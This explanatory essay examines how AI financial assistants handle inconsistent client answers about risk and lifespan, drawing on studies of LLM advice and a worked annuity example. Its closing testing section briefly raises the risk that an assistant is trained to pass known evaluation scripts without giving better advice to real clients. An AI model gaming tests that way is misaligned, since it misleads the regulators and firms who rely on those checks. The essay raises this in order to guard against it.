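There is strong evidence of noise in answers to the risk question, which many people answer differently when asked again. But the twins differed because of the wording, not noise. If the assistant asked Martin every month how likely he was to live to 85, he might say 55% each time. His retest reliability would be perfect, but the wording would still have influenced his decision. The idea of noise also assumes that a person has a true attitude from which their answers deviate, as Bakshi and colleagues state in their list of assumptions. If Infante and colleagues are right, some wishes have no such true value.

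Whether the adviser has a better estimate than the client depends on what is being estimated. Mortality tables predict lifespan better than most people do. For willingness to take risk, Kelley's estimate is better on average but can be worse for a particular client. For bequests, an adviser has no comparable way to improve on what the client says.

Kelley's formula makes the same adjustment for a client who has refused all financial risk for forty years as for one who ticked the most cautious box by mistake. An adviser who responded to the estimate as strongly as the AI models respond to older clients' answers would put about $50,000 more of a $300,000 pot into stocks than the stated answer implies. A 30% fall would then cost the cautious client $15,000 that they had asked not to risk, while the other client would probably benefit from the change. Bakshi and colleagues call the change an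 override for the first client and a correction for the second, and note that "one answer cannot tell the two apart". When they warned models about unreliable answers, the models recommended more stocks to the most cautious clients.

An adviser with forty years of account statements could tell the two clients apart and would have a better estimate than the formula's. That estimate would support leaving the answer unchanged. Bernheim and Rangel would substitute other people's choices for a person's own only in extreme cases, such as dementia, where most of the person's choices are suspect. Kelley's formula does something similar, to a lesser degree, to every client.

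The best evidence on whether clients would endorse a correction comes from Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball's *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020). They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting the same gambles in different ways. They then showed the students pairs of their own conflicting choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two cases. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised conflicting choices 46% of the time. By the end of that session, they showed 8.4% of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4%.

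Some students may have taken the invitation to reconsider as a sign that something was wrong and changed their answers to please the researchers. As a check, the researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed, and students changed those only 1.9% of the time. This rules out students who would change anything on request, but not students who guessed that consistency was the goal. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reduced the problem by first asking people which principles of choice they wanted to follow. Many then revised the decisions that broke those principles.

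These results also weaken Bernheim and Rangel's worry that asking people to choose between their conflicting choices could lead to an endless series of further choices. The students became more consistent as they reconsidered, so their choices, at least, seemed to be converging.

But people do not regard every inconsistency as an error. Benjamin and colleagues found no improvement on one principle, that a choice should not depend on background outcomes that did not happen. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) makes the general point that some people break the textbook rules on purpose and consider it rational.

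The students were also correcting their own answers, and nobody asked them to accept an adviser's figure instead. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in average willingness to take risk after reconsideration, although their estimates were imprecise. So there is little reason to think that cautious clients would, on reflection, endorse an adjustment that made all of them bolder. The results suggest that Martin and Neil might each want a single consistent answer if they were shown both questions, but they don't indicate which answer each would choose.

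High stakes also increase the harm a wrong correction can do. If the adviser talks Neil into the annuity and he dies at 70, he will have received $35,000 for his $100,000, and his children will get none of the rest. If the adviser leaves him with cash and he lives to 95, he could run out of money. But high stakes do justify taking more trouble to find out what he wants. At 65, the extra return from sharing risk with other annuity buyers is only about 1% a year, so delaying a $100,000 purchase for a year costs Neil roughly $1,000, as long as annuity prices don't change. At 85, the same delay would cost nearly $7,000.

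A better argument for intervening is that the assistant's question helped produce Neil's answer, so the assistant can't claim that leaving the answer alone is neutral or merely respects his wishes. This is a good reason to undo the question's influence, but not to replace Neil's wishes with those of people like him.

The adviser should therefore give both brothers the 48% figure, show them what they could spend and leave behind with and without the annuity, and point out any insurer that pays more. The adviser should also tell them that they may have chosen differently because they were asked different questions, since most people would want to know that before making a permanent decision. If Martin still wants the annuity and Neil still wants the cash, the adviser should help each do what he has chosen.

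## How an assistant should handle unstable answers

A human adviser who sees that Martin and Neil gave different answers can phone them both, but an AI assistant usually has one answer from one client and nothing to compare it with. Its developer could tell the model to trust the answer less, collect more answers, or ask the client about any discrepancy. Bakshi and colleagues tested all three remedies on the models whose swings they had measured, again measuring the share of savings the models recommended putting in stocks.

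### Telling the model to trust the answer less

The simplest remedy was to add a line to the prompt warning that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. This cut the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 percentage points in six of the seven models, and by 1.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing fell from 11.2 points to 5.2, close to the 4.6 that Kelley's formula implied.

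The line also changed the advice in a way the formula would not have. For clients who had refused all financial risk, it raised the average stock holding the models recommended from 4% to 22%. On a $300,000 pot, that is a rise from $12,000 to $66,000, so a 30% fall in the market would cost $19,800 instead of $3,600. For clients at the two highest levels of risk tolerance, it lowered the recommended stock holding by 6 to 8 percentage points. The models moved nearly everyone towards the same middling portfolio, whereas Kelley's formula moves each client towards what that person's own age, income and wealth predict, and would have shifted average advice by only about 2 points.

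The warning worked worse when the model knew little else about the client. The Basel and Berlin profiles contained hardly anything besides the risk rating, and among the people who had rated themselves 0 to 2 out of 10, the warning raised Claude Haiku 5.5's recommended stock share by 25 points. A firm that wants to give an answer less weight can adjust the score in ordinary software before sending it to the model, so that its staff can check the arithmetic and explain it to the client.

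### More questions, and how to average them

The researchers also gave the models the Basel and Berlin participants' ratings of how likely they would be to invest 10% of their income in a growth fund, 5% in a conservative stock and 10% in government bonds. These ratings cut the swing by 1.5 to 5.4 points in six models, but they shrank the differences between clients by about as much, so there was no detectable gain in steadiness relative to how much clients differed. They also made the advice more cautious, lowering the average recommended stock share by 5.8 to 12.1 points.

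Those questions were about three different products, so they did not measure one attitude three times. Repeating a measurement should work better, and psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate by how much:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of questions and ρ is the reliability of each one. With the American survey's reliability of 0.47, the average of three questions would have a reliability of 0.73, and the average of ten would have 0.90. Asking three questions would also raise the weight on the client's own answer in Kelley's estimate from 0.33 to about 0.60, because averaging cuts the noise variance to a third and leaves the stable part of the answer unchanged.

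The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but a client who is gloomy that day may answer all three questions too cautiously. Averaging also does not remove an error that every question shares. Three questions about the chance of living to 85 would get consistent answers, all with the live-to frame's bias. An assistant would have to vary the wording and, for returning clients, the day it asks. The 0.73 is only a calculated figure, because Bakshi and colleagues did not test a set of questions designed to measure the same attitude.

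### Asking about the discrepancy

Both remedies treat every client alike, so they cannot steady the advice for someone who ticked the wrong box without also making it less responsive to someone who has changed their mind. The third remedy was a single clarifying question. Bakshi and colleagues took 200 of the American households and showed the models each household's real 2007 answer as the client's previous one. They then wrote three versions of the client's current response. In the first, today's answer matched the previous one and the client confirmed it. In the second, today's answer was one level away and the client, when asked, explained that they had misunderstood the statements. In the third, the answer was also one level away, but the client said the change was deliberate.

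The question was the same every time: which statement fitted the client now, and whether any difference came from a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. The table gives the average percentage-point change in the recommended stock share, compared with the client whose answer had stayed the same.

| How the model was prompted | After a mistaken answer | After a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
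| Advice at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Advice at once, with the warning about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Clarifying question and reply, then advice | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| Same question and reply placed in one message | 2.0 | 36.2 |

The warning halved the response to both mistakes and real changes. The question removed almost all of the response to mistakes and kept the response to real changes. Among clients aged 60 and over, it cut the effect of a mistaken answer from 28.6 points to 1.2. Putting the question and reply in a single message worked about as well, so the information mattered more than the back-and-forth.

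This test is close to a best case because it involved no real users, and the researchers wrote every reply, all of them clear. They also supplied the question, so the test cannot show whether an assistant would notice a discrepancy and ask about it unprompted. The question offered uncertainty as an explanation, but no scripted client chose it. A real person who forms a preference while answering might well choose it. Ross and Lo leave for future research whether models give better advice after actively gathering information.

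The test also relied on a previous answer. Our client, talking to an assistant for the first time, has none.

### Creating a second answer

An assistant can get a second answer by asking the client the same question in the opposite frame. It can ask for their chance of living to 85, move on to other matters, then ask for their chance of dying by 85 and show them both answers. The nearest test with real people is the retirement experiment by Benjamin and colleagues, which showed students pairs of their own conflicting choices and let them change either, both or neither. The researchers estimate that the variance of random error in the choices had fallen by 70% by the end of the second session.

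That procedure took about an hour per session, and the students received $40.25 each time. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) re-examined the experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck and reran part of it with 451 people. Participants wanted to follow the standard rules of rational choice, but they treated breaking a rule as a mistake for only two of the simpler ones, including the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The researchers suggest that people may miss more complicated conflicts even when someone points them out. An assistant should therefore do the arithmetic itself and show the client that the two chances add up to well over 100%.

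Showing the gap does not close it. For lifespan, an assistant can replace the guess with a life table adjusted for health. It asks about smoking, diagnoses and treatment, which people can report more reliably than the year of their death. If the client's death rate at every age is k times the average, the chance of surviving t years becomes

p(t)^k

where p(t) is the figure from the official table. A 65-year-old man's chance of reaching 85 is 48%, so doubling his death rate cuts it to about 23%.

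The same formula shows whether a stated chance is plausible. The live-to answer of 55% implies death rates about 19% below average, and the die-by answer of 32% implies rates about 55% above it. *Defaulting 401(k) Assets into Payout Annuities For “Pretty Good” Lifetime Incomes* (Horneff, Maurer and Mitchell, 2025) uses death rates 32% above average for American men who did not finish high school and about 6% below for men who went to college, which put their chances of reaching 85 at 38% and 50%. Changing the wording moved people's answers by more than the gap between the least and most educated men. When a client with no serious illness says 32%, the wording of the question is a more likely cause than the client's health.

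The value of k has to come from published medical or actuarial data, because an LLM may invent a plausible number. Nobody seems to have tested whether this procedure makes AI advice about annuities more stable.

### Advice that holds for a range of answers

When answers stay unclear, an assistant can look for advice that is acceptable whichever answer is right. Horneff, Maurer and Mitchell studied a version of this problem by asking what an employer could safely do for retirees if it knew only the size of their accounts. They simulated 18 groups, which differed by sex, education, dislike of risk and wish to leave money behind. Putting 20% of any balance above $250,000 into an annuity that starts paying at 67 made every group better off, with gains ranging from $11, for the least educated men with a strong wish to leave money behind, to $13,598.

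For our client, that rule would put a fifth of the $50,000, or $10,000, into an annuity paying about $700 a year. The model can't safely recommend more to someone it knows almost nothing about. Even this amount is safe only for the average member of each group, and a client with advanced cancer would still lose.

Studies that assume more knowledge support larger annuity purchases. Pang and Warshawsky (2026), in *Integrating Social Security, Taxes, and Life Annuities in Retirement Income Strategies*, simulated retirees who differed in health, dislike of risk and wish to leave money, among other things. Annuitizing part of the savings, at once or gradually, beat both full annuitization and withdrawals alone in almost every case. The American life insurers' trade body paid for the study. The paper also summarises 2020 work by Munnell, Wettstein and Hou, which found that a 65-year-old with $250,000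 and no wish to leave a bequest did better spending 20% of the savings on an immediate annuity than buying none.

Partial annuitization does well in these studies because it limits the damage from annuitizing too much or too little. A client who keeps most of their savings can still leave money to heirs or pay for care, and American nursing homes now cost more than $100,000 a year, as Horneff, Maurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Retirement Financial Strategies*. But a healthy client with no heirs would probably gain from annuitizing more, and a very sick one from annuitizing nothing. An assistant that recommended that everybody annuitize a fifth of their savings would ignore these differences, as the 4% rule does.

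An assistant can also handle an unstable answer by suggesting that the person wait. Hershfield and colleagues point out that a delay lets people learn about their health and about interest rates before they commit. Buttarazzi (2026), in *Optimal Annuitization Time Under a Mortality Shock*, models a retiree whose health may suddenly worsen. The model uses the annuity's money's worth, which is the value of its payments, given the buyer's own survival chances, divided by its price. A diagnosis lowers that ratio. Depending on the retiree's health, investment returns and wish to leave money, the best plan may be to buy now, never, or only when savings cross some threshold, so the model does not support waiting as a general rule. It also makes buying look worse than it is, because it counts only expected money and gives no value to protection against outliving one's savings.

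Buying an annuity later is different from buying one now that starts paying later, and the second kind was less robust. In the simulations by Horneff, Maurer and Mitchell, automatically buying an annuity with payments starting at 80 left one of the 18 groups slightly worse off, and starting payments at 85 left two worse off.

### A conversation with our client

Suppose our client asks an assistant whether to spend $100,000 of the $300,000 on the annuity that pays $7,000 a year. The assistant first asks about income, spending, debts, health and family. The client gets $28,800 a year from Social Security and wants to spend $46,000, so savings have to supply the other $17,200. The client does not smoke, has no serious illness and has one daughter.

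The assistant then asks for the chance of living to 85 or beyond, and the client says 55%. A few questions later, it asks for the chance of dying at 85 or younger, and the client says 68%, which implies a 32% chance of living past 85. These figures are the averages from Payne and colleagues' first study, where each person saw only one wording, so someone who saw both might give more similar answers.

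As before, the first answer, about $100,000, makes the annuity look fairly priced, and the second, about $80,000, makes it look like poor value. Birungi and Hyndman found a similar discount from a modest change in belief. In their model, a retiree who expects to die five years earlier than the insurer assumes values an annuity at 80.7% of its price. An assistant that asked only one of the two questions would have reached a firm conclusion with no sign that the other question would reverse it.

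The assistant shows the client both answers and the official figure of 48%. It explains that people often answer these two questions differently, and asks whether anything in the client's health or family points to a longer or shorter life than average. The client says the question about dying made them think of their father, who had a heart attack at 70, but their own recent heart check was clear. The assistant works from 48%, perhaps a little less for the family history, and keeps 32% and 55% as the ends of a range.

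Next, the assistant checks whether the range matters. Without an annuity, spending $17,200 a year would use up the client's savings at 90, if they earn a steady 3% and we ignore inflation. The chance of living longer than that is 15% on the client's low answer, 29% on the official figures and 37% on the high answer. The assistant then sets out three plans with the same yearly spending.

| | No annuity | $60,000 annuity | $100,000 annuity |
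|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the daughter if the client dies at 75 | $206,000 | $174,000 | $152,000 |
| Left to the daughter if the client dies at 85 | $80,000 | $84,000 | $87,000 |
| Age when savings run out | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| Yearly income after that, besides Social Security | $0 | $4,200 | $7,000 |

If the client had no heirs, the annuity would be worth more than it costs whichever lifespan answer the client gave. When we repeat the earlier life-cycle calculation for someone who buys the $100,000 annuity and keeps the other $200,000, the annuity is worth about $122,000 to that person on the low answer and $139,000 on the high one. These figures are higher than the earlier $116,000 because the client can use the remaining savings to spend more in the early years, which the annuity alone does not allow.

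The daughter makes the decision harder, so the assistant asks about her last. It shows the client the table and asks how they feel about the daughter receiving $32,000 or $54,000 less if the client dies early, in return for more income after 90. The client would accept the smaller loss but not the larger.

The assistant recommends spending about $60,000 on an annuity, after comparing quotes from several insurers, and keeping $240,000. It explains that $100,000 or more would be better if the client stopped caring about an inheritance, and that the client should buy nothing if the daughter's inheritance came first or a doctor found a serious illness. Changing the lifespan answer within the range would not change the advice. The assistant also admits that no calculation shows $60,000 to be the best amount. It is a fifth of the pot, and the client has accepted its cost to the daughter.

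### What the extra questions cost

A long list of questions could drive people away, and those who leave may get no advice at all. The messages that Choukhmane and colleagues collected suggest that people don't volunteer much information. *Robo-advising* (2019) weighs the cost of asking the client against the risk of acting on an out-of-date estimate of their attitude to risk. Other researchers try to get more from each question. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses adaptive questions over repeated visits and tests them in a simulated robo-adviser. In *PreFER* (2026), the program proposes investments and the client scores them until a score is high enough, so the program doesn't need to work out the client's exact attitude to risk.

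The simulated users in the first of those designs have a fixed true preference, which the program gradually discovers. If asking a question partly creates the preference, there may be less to discover. A score can also depend on how the proposal is worded. An easier way to save time is to skip any question whose answer could not change the recommendation. For a healthy client with no heirs, the assistant could skip both lifespan questions.

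Clarifying questions have a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, with help from an AI assistant. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Some of the assistant's answers broke a requirement the participants had been given, for example by recommending an option that missed a deadline.

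Few participants found the questions a burden, and those who answered them felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the recommendation than people who had answered no questions (55 seconds against 81), and accepted flawed recommendations unchanged more often (52% against 39%). Errors were easiest to miss on the topics the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with such errors, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Some of the extra trust was deserved, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences, and participants also accepted more of the correct recommendations.

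Nobody in that study was choosing an annuity, and a person spending $60,000 would probably check more carefully than the participants did. But our client has just answered questions about health, death and a daughter, and may assume that the assistant also has the insurer's terms right. The assistant should tell the client to confirm the price, the yearly income and the cancellation period with the insurer.

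A clarifying question also frames the choice. It suggests that a changed answer needs an excuse, and showing someone their earlier answer may pull them back to it. In the scripted test, the exchange lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's recommended stock share by 2.8 points even for clients whose answer had not changed. Robinson and Comerford found that asking British adults any question about lifespan made them less keen on annuities. No question is neutral, but an assistant can vary the order, show both answers side by side and show the client the table of consequences before asking for a decision.

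Bakshi and colleagues suggest storing returning clients' past answers and averaging them. The record would include what people said about their health, their fears and their children. It would also show an insurer which wording had made each client most eager to buy. A firm could store and date only the answers that bear on advice, let clients see and delete them, and bar its sales staff from using them. If a client deletes the record, the assistant can still ask the two-frame questions, which don't rely on past answers.

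Waiting a year to make a $60,000 purchase would also cost our client about $600, and waiting until 70 would cost roughly 8%, or about $5,000, if annuity prices stayed the same. A year's delay is worth the money if the client is expecting medical results, but not if they are only putting off an unpleasant subject, because nothing they learn in that year will make the decision easier.

### A test before release

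A firm or regulator can check most of this before an assistant talks to any customer, by sending the same scripted client through twice with one detail changed. Comparing a cautious client with a bold one is not enough, because an assistant that overreacts to a single answer will still pass.

| What changes between the two conversations | What the advice should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Stay nearly the same |
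| The risk answer, replaced by the same real person's answer from a later survey | Move modestly, or prompt a question |
| The wording of the lifespan question, with the client giving the average answer to each wording | Stay the same |
| The client's explanation of a changed answer, from a mistake to a deliberate change | Follow only the deliberate change |
| The client's reply to the clarifying question, from a clear one to "I'm not sure" | Become a range or a smaller purchase |
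| A serious illness, added to the profile | Turn against the annuity |

An assistant that always gave the same recommendation would pass every test in which the advice should stay the same, so testers should also include cases in which the advice should change. They should set the pass marks in advance. Bakshi and colleagues required their clarifying question to reduce the response to mistaken answers, keep at least 80% of the response to a deliberate change, and move a stable client's stock share by less than 3 points. All seven models met the first two conditions, and six met the third.

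For an annuity, the simplest measure is the share of scripted clients whose recommendation flips. About 400 pairs of conversations would estimate that share to within 5 percentage points at little cost. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $161 in fees for their 77,014 requests, though full conversations would cost more per client.

Scripts can't show how people behave after a conversation, so the firm also needs a small trial with real users. The firm could follow Zheng and colleagues and plant an error in some recommendations, such as an overstated yearly income. If people who answer the assistant's questions miss the error more often than people who don't, the firm should change how the assistant presents its advice before release.

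A firm could also train an assistant to pass a known set of scripts without improving its advice to real clients. Bakshi and colleagues therefore recommend testing on a firm's own returning clients instead of a fixed public set of scripts. A regulator could write new scripts for each inspection and keep them secret until it has the results.
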